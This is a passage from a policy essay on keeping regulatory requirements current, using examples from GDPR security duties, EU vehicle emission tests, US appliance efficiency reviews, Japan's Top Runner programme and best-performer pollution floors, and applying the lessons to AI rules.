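One example is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which means logging in with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint. The form lists identity theft and the misuse of accounts as the threats. Suppose an answer scores 1 if it points to the state of science, 2 if it points to the state of the art and 3 if it points to the generally accepted rules. If the experts' answers score 2, 3 and 2 on recognition, and 2, 2 and 3 on practice, MFA averages 2.33 on both axes. It counts as state of the art but is moving towards the generally accepted rules.

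Those scores are invented, but the classification of MFA as state of the art is real. UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a presentation by a consultancy that belongs to the task force, shows MFA in that category, and the guideline's 2025 edition keeps it as a core measure. The presentation uses encryption that can resist quantum computers as a made-up example of something that has not yet reached the state of the art. It is dated April 2025, the month in which OpenSSL released a version with such algorithms. Under the guideline, a measure becomes state of the art when it enters the market, but products should also have been tested successfully in practice. A new technique can meet one of these conditions for years without meeting the other.

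MFA is itself moving from the state of the art toward the generally accepted rules. The German consumer federation vzbv checked the apps of 121 digital services in January 2024 and concluded that most companies evidently regard two-factor login as the state of the art, although industries differed widely (vzbv 2024). Once nearly everyone has adopted a technique, it belongs with the generally accepted rules, and the state of the art should be something better.

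An attacker with a convincing fake login page can capture both a password and the code that the victim receives by text message, and use them at once. A hardware security key resists this attack because it responds only to the genuine site. Germany's federal IT security office (BSI) says in *Two-factor Authentication* that hardware-based methods offer the highest level of security, and Bavaria's (LSI) has issued a guide to phishing-resistant login, *Phishing-resistente Multifaktor-Authentifizierung* (2025). A single rating for "MFA" covers both text-message codes and hardware keys, so a firm that only wants to comply can buy the cheapest method, although Bartels and colleagues warn that methods aren't all equivalent.

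Who does the rating also matters. The members named in TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"* come mostly from companies that sell security products or advice. One is from CrowdStrike, a large vendor of software that detects attacks on individual computers, and the guideline includes such software among its measures. These companies are tempted to set the rules high, whereas firms that help write rules they will have to pay for, as with good practice in British workplaces, can be expected to set them low. CyberCompare did find that some recommendations go far beyond what insurers and a common international standard require. Anonymous scoring and published reasons help, but they don't prevent every problem. The 2023 edition supported MFA by claiming that stolen or weak passwords cause 81% of all data breaches. That figure came from a 2017 Verizon report, so it was six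 years old, and it covered only breaches that involved hacking.

The guideline leaves out cost because whether a measure is worth its price depends on the firm, so it covers only part of Article 32. A hospital can use it to check whether a technique is state of the art, but must still work out for itself whether it has to buy that technique.

### How courts and regulators enforce the duty

In 2019 attackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and data on more than six million people appeared online. One of those people sued the agency for about €500, fearing that somebody would misuse the data. The Bulgarian courts referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023 (case C-340/21).

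The court held that a breach alone does not prove that the security measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, and no measure can eliminate it. A judge must therefore assess the actual measures against the actual risks. But in a claim for damages, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, much as British mine owners had to prove their case. An expert report may help, but the court did not treat one as always necessary or sufficient.

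This is a sensible division. Victims can't see inside a tax agency's network, so most of them would get nothing if they had to prove fault. If every breach counted as proof of fault, a careful firm would be no better off than a careless one and would have less reason to be careful. Putting the burden of proof on firms also gives them a reason to record which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, because they may have to produce those records years later.

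Regulators can fine a firm without waiting for a lawsuit. A breach of Article 32 alone carries a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, in the EU, and other articles that often apply to the same failure carry twice that. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and its French counterpart, the CNIL, imposed these three:

| Organisation | Fine | What the regulator found missing |
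|---|---|---|
| British Airways (ICO, October 2020) | £20 million | MFA on remote access, limits on what each account could reach, rigorous testing |
| Advanced, a supplier of software to the health service (ICO, March 2025) | £3.07 million | MFA on every system, thorough scanning for vulnerabilities, adequate patching |
| France Travail, the French employment agency (CNIL, January 2026) | €5 million | Robust authentication, logging that could reveal unusual activity, limits on which files advisers could open |

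Article 32 does not mention MFA, but in every one of these cases the regulator treated weak login security as a failure to comply with the article. Advanced had installed MFA on many of its systems, but the attackers came in through a customer account that didn't have it. The requirement became more specific without an amendment, as a state-of-the-art duty is meant to allow.

These organisations were fined for lacking measures that most security staff would have called basic, not for overlooking the newest technique. The regulators were in effect enforcing the generally accepted rules, a lower standard than the state of the art. Three fines are a small sample, and regulators pick cases they can win, so the duty may well be leading firms to do more than the basics. But a firm with complete MFA, prompt patching and decent logs is probably at little risk at present of being fined because a rival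 has a better system.

### What a firm can know before a breach

Critics of open-ended duties object that compliance is judged only after harm has occurred. All three fines followed attacks, and after a successful attack a regulator can nearly always name a measure that would have stopped it. The ruling in C-340/21 offers some protection against hindsight, because a court must judge the measures against the risks and may not infer fault from the breach.

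A drafter can also change the lateness. The Kalkar reactor needed a licence under a clause even more open than Article 32, so the state had to apply that clause in advance. German law makes operators of critical infrastructure demonstrate their security periodically, even if nothing has gone wrong, and data protection authorities have the power to audit. Regulators don't check every small business in advance because doing so would take a lot of skilled staff.

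The firms in the cases above could mostly tell what the law required, despite the related complaint that firms learn this only when a regulator tells them they have failed. The ICO noted that some of the measures British Airways lacked were available in the Microsoft operating system it was already using. France Travail had identified most of the appropriate measures in its own risk assessments but had not put them in place.

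Those cases were easy, but the complaint has more force for a firm that has done the basics and is considering the next step. Suppose it has MFA with codes sent by text message and is considering hardware keys for 5,000 employees at €50 each, or €250,000. The TeleTrusT guideline won't settle whether to buy them, and Article 32 provides no formula. The firm can compare the alternatives, estimate the risk and keep a dated record of its reasons. If it decides carefully but wrongly, a regulator can take the care into account when setting the fine. This still leaves more uncertainty than a fixed rule would, which the Constitutional Court openly accepted in order to keep the law current.

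### When the list becomes the standard

The third objection, for which there is decent evidence, is that regulators and auditors faced with an open phrase will use a familiar checklist. German law lets critical industries propose their own security standards, which the federal IT security office can approve as meeting the state of the art. The office approved the first, for water and sanitation, in August 2017. Bartels and colleagues write that it remains unclear which criteria the industry used to choose the requirements or the office used to approve them. Schmitz observes that industry associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. A busy auditor may likewise treat the TeleTrusT guideline as the whole duty, although its publishers call it a starting point that can't replace an assessment of the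 individual case, and Clyde & Co describes it as an orientation for "minimum" measures.

A list under a state-of-the-art duty is still easier to change than one written into law. TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition of its *State of the art* every two years, with smaller revisions in between. The 2025 edition added business continuity, crisis management and protection against attacks on AI systems. The list also doesn't replace the legal duty, so a regulator who knows of a serious weakness in a listed measure can still act on it. Agencies had much less room to respond to such weaknesses under FIPS 140 validation.

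Regulators have to use that room, though, and so far they have mostly fined firms for missing the basics. A drafter can help by defining each measure by the attack it must withstand. Requiring "login that a fake website cannot capture" would rule out codes sent by text message from the start, whereas requiring "multi-factor authentication" allows them for as long as anyone sells them. The drafter can also set deadlines for revising the list. TeleTrusT's two-year cycle is only a trade association's own goal, and a regulator that adopts such a list without a revision date may find auditors still using the first edition in ten years.

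## Scheduling increases and reviews

A drafter who wants a requirement to keep rising can write the timing into the rule instead of relying on a voluntary cycle like TeleTrusT's. The usual ways of doing this differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing, which is quite likely when it is short of staff or dislikes the rule.

| Device | If the regulator does nothing | What it needs from the regulator |
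|---|---|---|
| Steps announced years ahead | The requirement rises on the date | A good forecast of what firms can achieve, and a test that still works when the date comes |
| Compulsory periodic review | The requirement stays put unless someone sues | Enough staff to finish every review on time |
| Ban on weakening | The requirement stays put | Confidence in each increase, since there is no way back |
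| Expiry date | The requirement disappears | A replacement ready before the date |

Requiring a review of a standard and banning any weakening of it creates a ratchet, meaning that the requirement can rise but not easily fall. Scheduled increases take effect without another decision once they are law, but someone has to choose the numbers years in advance, perhaps based on what the leading firms already achieve.

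### Euro limits and the laboratory test

The European Union tightened its emission standards for cars in announced steps. A manufacturer can't sell a new model in the EU until it passes an official test, called type approval, and from Euro 1 in 1992 onwards each standard lowered the pollution a car could emit in that test. In 2007 the EU set two limits at once on diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The limit was 180 milligrams per kilometre under Euro 5, from 2009, and 80 under Euro 6, from 2014. Manufacturers therefore had seven years' notice of the lower limit.

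The European emissions test for cars hardly changed between 1992 and 2017. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds with gentler acceleration than most drivers use. Engineers knew the pattern and could tune an engine to it. According to the OECD's *Real-world vehicle emissions*, the NOx limit fell by a factor of five between Euro 1 and Euro 5, while emissions on the road stayed more or less constant.

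The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, used portable equipment to measure what cars emitted in traffic. ICCT's *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014) put the average Euro 6 car at seven times the limit. A later ICCT comparison produced lower multiples:

| Standard | Limit (mg/km) | Average multiple on the road | Average on the road (mg/km) |
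|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 180 | 4.1 | about 740 |
| Euro 6 | 80 | 4.5 | 360 |

On these figures, the last step reduced emissions on the road even though the test stayed the same. The limit fell by 56% and road emissions fell by 51% (only about 24% with the 2014 multiple). But the average car still emitted far more than the limit, and only 10% of the Euro 6 cars would have met it on the road.

Some of the gap came from cheating. A defeat device is a part or software that turns emission controls down outside test conditions. EU law banned such devices, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had installed software that detected when a car was being tested. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* later examined about 1,400 government tests conducted under controlled settings and found "extreme" emissions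 in roughly 42% of them, which for most tests meant at least three or four times the limit. At that level, the ICCT considers a prohibited device almost certain, but this is an inference from the emissions, not a legal finding against each model.

A few of the cars in the 2014 study were much cleaner than the rest, so technology was not the obstacle. Trucks are even better evidence, because ICCT (2017) found that those built to the equivalent standard, Euro VI, did not systematically emit much more on the road than in their certification tests. The 24 trucks and buses in that study averaged about 210 mg/km of NOx, according to Just Auto, so a heavy truck emitted less per kilometre than an average diesel car. The ICCT attributed this largely to differences in regulation. Truck makers already had to show that vehicles in service stayed clean on the road, whereas car makers had to meet their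 limits only in a laboratory (Imperial College London, *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average than allowed*). Trucks also have more room for exhaust treatment, so the difference in testing may not explain the whole gap.

The EU added a road test to type approval for cars from 2017. At first the test allowed about twice the laboratory limit, which the article *Dirty diesel cars tested* described as effectively the first time a Euro standard had raised an emission limit. But a limit of about 160 mg/km on the road was far stricter in practice than 80 mg/km in a laboratory, because the average car was emitting 360 mg/km. Models that already had approval were exempt from the new test, so older designs could stay on sale for a while.

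A drafter who schedules lower limits should therefore schedule revisions of the test as well. AI rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power have a similar weakness, because someone has to define which computing counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one. If the rule counts only the final model's training, the developer can stay below the threshold while benefiting from the computing used to train the more powerful model. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training a stronger model that helped to train it.

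### The appliance review and its backlog

The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, as amended, requires the Department of Energy to review its efficiency standards and forbids it to weaken them. The act covers more than 60 categories of appliances and equipment, from refrigerators to industrial pumps. When the department sets a standard, it must choose the greatest improvement in efficiency that is technologically feasible and economically justified.

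Congress added a general review duty in 2007. Within six years of each final rule, the department must either propose a new standard or publish a finding that the old one needs no change. If it finds that no change is needed, it must decide again within three years, according to the Congressional Research Service. If it proposes an update, the final rule is due two years later, and manufacturers then usually have three or five years to comply. Final rules can therefore be eight years apart even if the department meets every deadline.

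The department has missed many deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) traces the backlog to the 1990s and reports that 33 rulemakings were late in August 2021, equal to about half the standards in the programme. In one case, the department amended its standard for computer-room air conditioners in 2012, opened a review in 2019 and finished it in 2023.

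Workload explains much of this. Sixty categories on a six-year cycle mean ten new reviews a year. The department says a revision typically takes at least three years, so it could have 30 under way at any time. But some delays had other causes. Officials signed four final rules in 2016 but didn't publish them until January 2020, after California and an environmental group sued and a federal court ordered publication. In a separate settlement, the department agreed to release 20 more over 2023 and 2024. Review deadlines are much more effective when outsiders can enforce them in court.

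### Attempts to loosen the appliance standards

The Act's anti-backsliding provision bars the department from lowering a product's minimum efficiency or raising its maximum energy use. In May 2025 the department nevertheless announced 24 actions to cut back efficiency and water standards, 21 of them proposed rules. It argued, among other things, that the provision protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, and that it doesn't apply to products the statute never named. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) calls the plan illegal and says courts are unlikely to accept such a strained reading, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

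Of the two actions that took effect as final rules, one repealed the definition of a showerhead and the other withdrew a class of gas products from the programme. Neither directly challenged the required levels. A law that forbids lowering those levels but lets the regulator redefine what they apply to has a fairly large loophole.

The provision also binds only the department, so Congress and the president were able to revoke three recent increases in 2025, for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. Courts can also undo an increase. In June 2026 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider a challenge to rules for furnaces and water heaters (Farah, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*, 2026), and in August the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for states that had challenged the 2024 standards for stoves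 and cooktops. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Considers Delaying Two Efficiency Deadlines* (2026) reported that gas trade groups also want a delay, with compliance dates in October 2026 and December 2028 moved to January 2030.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed making future increases harder. Over 30 years, a new standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10% or save at least 2 quadrillion British thermal units (quads). *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (Department of Energy, 2026) presents this as protecting consumer choice and lowering costs. *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (Walton, 2026) reports that efficiency advocates object that the country will lose energy savings, while manufacturers welcome a more predictable process but don't want it to "apply retroactively to standards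 already finalized". Manufacturers have presumably already paid to meet those standards, and a rollback would help rivals that haven't.

Setting a minimum size for increases has some merit. The Congressional Research Service tested a threshold of 0.3 quads on 26 rulemakings from 2013 to 2017. The threshold would have stopped 14 of them, which together accounted for only 8% of the energy saved. A regulator with a backlog could reasonably give up those 14 to finish the others on time. But a threshold doesn't require the regulator to use the spare time that way. A bill that passed the House in February 2026 would combine a threshold with an end to the six-year review. It would also remove the ratchet by letting the department revoke standards.

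There is a reasonable argument for allowing regulators to reverse some increases. In 2016 the department estimated that the most efficient option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quads over 30 years, and by 2021 it had cut that estimate to 0.25. Estimates will sometimes be wrong by more than that, and officials who know they can never reverse an increase may choose a smaller one. For a safety rule, it seems better to ban changes that reduce protection but allow changes in how that protection is achieved. A regulator could then drop a required test that turned out to be useless, but only if it replaced the test with something at least as protective.

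Putting an expiry date on a requirement to force a review rewards inaction by anyone who wants the requirement gone. An executive order of April 2025 directed US agencies to add conditional expiry dates to certain energy regulations and, as far as the law permits, to treat the rules as void once those dates pass. An expiry date can help raise standards if it applies to a permission instead. For example, after the cut-off for FIPS 140-2 certificates, a vendor that had done nothing could no longer sell its module for new federal systems.

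### The version in force or a fixed edition

When a law or contract refers to a technical standard, it can name one edition or point to whichever version is in force. Naming one edition gives firms certainty, but that edition becomes outdated. Pointing to the version in force means the requirement rises automatically when the standard does, but it also lets the standards body change firms' obligations without the regulator's approval.

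The US Defense Department tried the second approach. Its standard contract clause on cybersecurity required contractors to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, which sets requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024) notes that the clause named no revision, and that the department read it as meaning the most current one. That was the version in effect when the department invited bids, so a new revision would apply one contract at a time.

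On 2 May 2024, less than two weeks before NIST published Revision 3, the department replaced this clause with one that named Revision 2. Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements* (2024) reports that the official reasons were to give industry time to adapt and the department time to align its supporting systems. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024) accepts that the requirements were meant to evolve with the threats, but calls the move to Revision 3 a significant undertaking and welcomes the freeze.

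These are sensible reasons for a delay, but the department set no end date. NSF's *NIST 800-171 Rev 3 Class Deviation for Controlled Unclassified Information* says the old requirements apply "until further communication". More than two and a half years later, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, still enforces Revision 2. In July 2026 it also suspended the next phase of its programme for certifying contractors' security, which had been due in November. It now relies on self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

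SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has said the certification programme should become more dynamic and rely less on checks at a single point in time. More than half of those who responded to the department's consultation supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force set out short- and medium-term steps in October. A proposed rule for contractors across the federal government is moving towards Revision 3 (NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*), so a company with military and civilian contracts could have to follow two editions at once.

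A drafter can avoid most of this by naming an edition and saying when its successor will replace it. For example, the clause could require Revision 2 until 18 months after NIST publishes a successor, and the successor from then on. The regulator could postpone the change by six months at a time if it published its reasons each time. Contractors would get their transition period, and the freeze would end unless the regulator extended it.

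### How far a rule falls behind

Suppose an AI capability doubles every *d* months, a regulator revises its rule every *T* months, and each revision takes *D* months to draft. The evidence behind a rule is *D* months old when the rule takes effect and *T* + *D* months old when the next version replaces it. By then, the capability has grown by a factor of 2^((*T* + *D*)/*d*) since the evidence was gathered.

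If the relevant quantity doubles every six months and the rule is reviewed every 24 months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, before the next review, assuming drafting takes no time. If drafting takes nine months, growth from the start of drafting to the next review rises to a factor of 2^5.5, or about 45, and the rule is already out of date by a factor of about 2.8 on its first day.

For a measured doubling time, the best-known source is METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It times how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress in 2024 and 2025 looked faster, at about four months per doubling. The pace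 may well have changed since, so a drafter should use the newest estimate available, and the difference is large:

| Timetable | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 24 months, 9 to draft | 26 | 304 |
| Review every 6 months, 9 to draft | 4.4 | 13 |
| Review every 6 months, 3 to draft | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Even at the slower pace, the appliance law's eight years between final rules would allow a more than 13,000-fold increase. Casper and colleagues recommend revisiting AI thresholds, and the rules for what counts towards them, quarterly or every six months, which seems reasonable given these figures.

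The formula measures growth in a capability, not growth in danger. A model that can work on tasks 26 times as long isn't 26 times as dangerous, and safeguards may have improved in the meantime. But capabilities can arrive in jumps, and a single new one might matter more than years of steady growth. The formula also assumes that the regulator finishes on time and that firms comply at once, so *D* has to include any delay or transition period. It applies mainly to tests and safeguards, not to duties such as incident reporting, which go out of date more slowly.

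A drafter can also work backwards from the growth that seems tolerable. To keep growth to a factor of four, *T* + *D* can't exceed two doubling times. At seven months per doubling, that is 14 months, which leaves five months between reviews if drafting takes nine. At four months per doubling, the limit is eight months, which is less than the drafting time alone. No review schedule would then be frequent enough, so the regulator would have to draft faster or let events trigger an update, such as by requiring a new test as soon as a model easily passes the old one.

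## Setting the requirement by the best performers

To set a timetable of increases, a regulator has to forecast what firms will be able to do. It can avoid some of the guesswork by finding out what the best firms already do and requiring the rest to catch up. In the earlier example of two firms, a regulator offering a safe harbour had to know that the leader would choose 8 on its own, whereas under this method it would just measure the leader. Japan, the United States and the European Union all have rules of this kind. But the leader can predict how the regulator will use the measurement, and may behave differently as a result.

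### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has had efficiency standards for appliances since 1980. Officials seldom revised the early standards and set them mostly by negotiating with industry (Arakawa and Akimoto 2015, *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*). By the 1990s, new models were no longer more efficient than the ones they replaced (Nordqvist, *The Top Runner policy concept*). The government responded in 1999 with the Top Runner programme, which now covers 32 products, including building materials such as windows (Kim 2025, *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*).

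The official brochure *Top Runner Program* (2015) describes how a working group sets a target. With industry's help, the group measures the efficiency of every model on the market. It then excludes specialty goods, such as custom-made products and those that rely on an unproven technology. It sets the target at the efficiency of the best remaining model plus the improvement it expects from new technology, and picks a target year three to ten years ahead. The process generally takes about a year and a half. In the target year, the average efficiency of each manufacturer's products, weighted by the number shipped, must meet the target.

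Suppose the best refrigerator uses 400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year and the group expects a 10% improvement, so the target is 360. A manufacturer that ships 60,000 refrigerators using 340 kWh and 40,000 using 390 averages 360 and complies. The less efficient model can stay on sale, so the regulator doesn't have to show that every product could reach 360 at a reasonable price. The brochure contrasts this with American minimum standards, which take much longer to set.

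Most products improved by more than the government had forecast, as these figures from Kim show:

| Product | Period | Expected gain | Achieved gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | 2006–2010 | 16.3% | 40.9% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| TV sets | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| Air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

The air conditioners did not exceed expectations, although Kim writes that every category did. For 13 product groups combined, the energy-efficiency website bigEE lists an expected gain of 35% and an actual gain of 48%.

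Beating a forecast by that much is good news for electricity bills, but it also suggests that some targets asked for less than manufacturers could do. And some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Arakawa and Akimoto's history of air conditioners is more informative because it shows how fast efficiency rose each year, with and without a target to reach:

| Period | Improvement per year |
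|---|---|
| 1988–1998, before Top Runner | 0.9% |
| 1999–2004, first target | 3.4% |
| To 2005, between targets | 0.2% |
| 2006–2010, second target | 2.6% |
| 2010–2013, after the second target | 0.1% |

The targets evidently sped up progress, but it almost stopped whenever manufacturers reached one, so between rounds the minimum standard was also a ceiling. The gap between the targets lasted only about a year. The later pause may be partly explained by the main components already being close to their technical limits by 2006.

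The second target was also much more expensive. The first had no statistically significant effect on prices, while the second raised them by about 19%. Arakawa and Akimoto estimate that the two together saved money, but that the second alone cost 26,800 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. For personal computers and microwave ovens, the Japanese research institute RIETI put the cost at around 100,000 yen per tonne. Even when the best product on the market shows that a standard is possible, somebody still has to decide whether making everyone meet it is worth the cost.

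### The US floor for hazardous pollutants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) originally had to decide one by one which air pollutants were hazardous enough to regulate. It listed eight between 1970 and 1990, according to the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2008). Congress then listed 191 substances in the Clean Air Act itself and told EPA to base emission limits on what the cleanest plants achieve. The aim was for plants to pollute no more than "their best performing peers", a phrase quoted in D.C. Circuit (2024).

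Under the U.S. Code, a new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant, and limits for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of them.

In an industry with 50 plants, the best-performing 12 per cent is six plants. If those six emit 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 units, their average is 2, so EPA can't set a limit for existing plants above 2. At a limit of 2, four plants already comply and the other 46 have to improve, including the two at 3 that helped to set the floor. A new plant can emit no more than the best existing plant, which emits 1.

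EPA may not relax this floor on grounds of cost. The agency considers cost at the next step, when it adopts a stricter "beyond-the-floor" limit if one is practicable, as D.C. Circuit (2015) explains. Plant owners can therefore be sure that somebody has already met the floor, and the public that EPA can't negotiate a weaker one.

The floor isn't automatically recalculated as plants improve, however. If EPA repeated the calculation after every plant above 2 had come down to exactly 2, the best six of the 46 plants would emit 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the floor would fall to 1.67. Another round would lower it to 1.44, and further rounds would take it towards 1, even if nobody had invented anything. The Act requires EPA to review the technology at least every eight years, but the court rejected environmental groups' argument that each review needs a new floor, according to Justia's *Nat'l Assoc.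 for Surface Finishing v. EPA* (2015). The best performers therefore set the minimum once, and any later tightening depends on EPA's judgement.

Allowances for variable emissions can also weaken a standard based on the best performers. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so EPA adds a margin to let a plant as good as the leaders comply all year. NACAA (2012), the association of state and local air agencies, complained that EPA's proposed margins for industrial boilers were far too generous. In most subcategories, the floor based on the single best boiler was laxer than the floor based on the average of the best 12%, when it should have been at least as strict. For example, if the best boiler emits 1 and gets a margin of 1.5, its floor is 2.5, while a leading group that averages 2 and gets a margin of 0.3 has a floor of 2.3.

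### When the best five are everyone

Twelve per cent of a small industry may be less than one plant. The Act therefore has a separate rule for categories with fewer than 30 sources, under which EPA averages the performance of the best five (EPA (2015) sets out both methods). Those five are a fairly select group in a category of 29 plants, but they are half the industry if there are only ten.

In an industry of five firms with one plant each, the "best five" include every plant. If they emit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units, the floor is the industry average of 4, and four of the five already meet it. A further problem is that the worst plant can move the floor more than the best plant can. The floor loosens to 6 if the worst plant doubles its emissions to 20, but tightens only to 3.8 if the best plant cuts its emissions to zero.

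A drafter could count only the best two firms, which gives 1.5. But then the requirement for the whole industry depends on two firms that know they set it, and if the second slips from 2 to 3, the requirement loosens from 1.5 to 2. Frontier AI has this problem from the start because so few developers build the most capable models. The EU's Code of Practice refers to best practice as accepted among AI providers, so this small group will largely decide what counts as best practice.

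### Europe's best-available-techniques documents

The EU sets requirements more through discussion than by calculating averages. Under its directive on industrial emissions, a bureau in Seville coordinates a working group for each industry, in which governments, companies and environmental organisations compare data from plants across Europe. Each group describes the best available techniques (BAT), the most effective ones that a plant in its industry can adopt on viable terms. The European Commission's *Science at the heart of EU Policy* credits the process with producing consensus in the sectors that affect the environment most.

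The conclusions are legally binding and usually give a range of emissions that plants using the techniques achieve. National authorities then set each plant's limits. They could generally choose the lenient end of the range until a 2024 amendment required them to set the strictest limits the plant can achieve within it. A range can easily turn a minimum standard into a ceiling, because a plant at the lenient end is already "using BAT" and has no legal reason to go further.

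Reaching consensus is slow. *The Seville Process*, by the federation of German industry (BDI), says that a document typically takes five years from the start of work to adoption. Existing plants then generally have another four years to comply, so a plant may be meeting a requirement based on data that is eight or nine years old. The EEB (2024), a federation of environmental groups, wants the process to anticipate the techniques that the EU's climate and pollution goals will need. That seems right for an industry in transition, although a group will probably argue for longer if it has to agree on techniques with a short record. An AI capability that doubles every seven months would grow by a factor of about 380 during five years of drafting.

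### Why a leader might hide what it can do

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyzes an enterprise whose planners use this year's performance to set next year's target. The enterprise has to weigh the reward for a good result now against the harder target that follows. The tendency to hold back good performance for this reason is called the ratchet effect.

Suppose a firm meets a minimum safety level of 5 and could raise its level to 8. The improvement costs 3 a year, and customers will pay 9 a year extra for it as long as it is unusual. The firm gains 6 in the first year. In response, the regulator raises the minimum to 8 for the second year. Customers stop paying extra because every firm must now provide the same safety, so the firm loses 3 that year. Its total gain over the two years is 3.

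If the firm holds back in the first year and improves in the second, it gains 6, because this example has no third year in which the regulator could respond. It earns twice as much by waiting. If the regulator had left the minimum at 5, the firm would have improved at once and gained 12.

Real industries have no final year. If the higher minimum lasts three years, the firm earns 6 once but then pays 9, so it does better never to reveal what it can achieve.

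How often firms behave like this is less clear. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the idea in a laboratory labour market where workers who produced a lot could expect tougher requirements or lower pay. Workers held back substantially, but competition nearly eliminated the effect. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, warn that the tests used in earlier studies of managers can detect a ratchet effect that isn't there. The pauses in air-conditioner efficiency are consistent with the theory, but manufacturers may simply have seen no reason to do more.

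### Why a leader might show it off

A higher requirement also applies to the leader's competitors and may hurt them more. Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006) models both incentives. In the model, a regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper ways of meeting it, the regulator revises the standard after seeing the results, and the firms then compete for customers. A firm that innovates cuts its own costs and raises its rivals' costs through the stricter standard. But it also has to meet that standard and pay for the research, and some of its discovery may leak to rivals.

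Puller solved the model numerically for one firm and for two identical firms, first with a regulator that has to stick to its original standard and then with one that can revise it:

| Firms | Regulator | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Must keep its standard | 0.12 | 98% |
| One | May revise it | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two | Must keep its standard | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two | May revise it | 0.08 | 99% |

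A lone firm facing a regulator that can revise the standard doesn't innovate at all. With two firms, innovation falls only slightly, because a firm that holds back risks letting its rival raise the standard instead.

The oil company Unocal is an extreme example of this. In June 1991 it gave the California Air Resources Board research showing that refiners could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply. That November the board adopted a standard that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not disclosed. Unocal announced the patent in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, and courts later allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint over the nondisclosure. The case ended in 2005, when Chevron bought Unocal and agreed to stop enforcing its gasoline patents.

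DuPont's case is less clear. It supported the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals and spent more than $400 million on substitutes, while smaller producers had none ready. Puller reports analysts' claims that DuPont wanted an advantage over its rivals, but the ozone layer benefited even if they are right. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) similarly finds that companies sometimes seek stricter health and safety standards on their own products and supply selected information to get them. A regulator should probably welcome such information, check it against other sources, and require anyone who proposes a technique to declare any patents on it.

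### When each incentive wins

A firm can gain by holding back innovation when it has no close competitor or when rivals can easily copy its technique. In Puller's two-firm model, innovation drops from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of a discovery leaks to the other firm, and to zero at 80%. This is a problem for safety because the public benefits most when every firm can copy a good safeguard. A firm that expects rivals to copy its safeguards will need another reason to develop them.

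A leader gains from revealing a technique when it can protect the technique and the regulator is willing to impose it on firms that will struggle. In the model, that willingness depends on the gap between firms' compliance costs. When one firm's costs are slightly higher, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive, and the leader gains little by innovating further. With a larger gap, the regulator sets a very high standard that drives the weaker firm out, and the leader invests heavily to bring this about. With a still larger gap, the regulator sets no standard. Puller cautions that these results depend on the chosen functions and numbers, so the thresholds don't transfer to any real industry. A drafter can still ask whether the next increase would merely inconvenience a leader's rivals or drive them out of business.

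### Measuring independently

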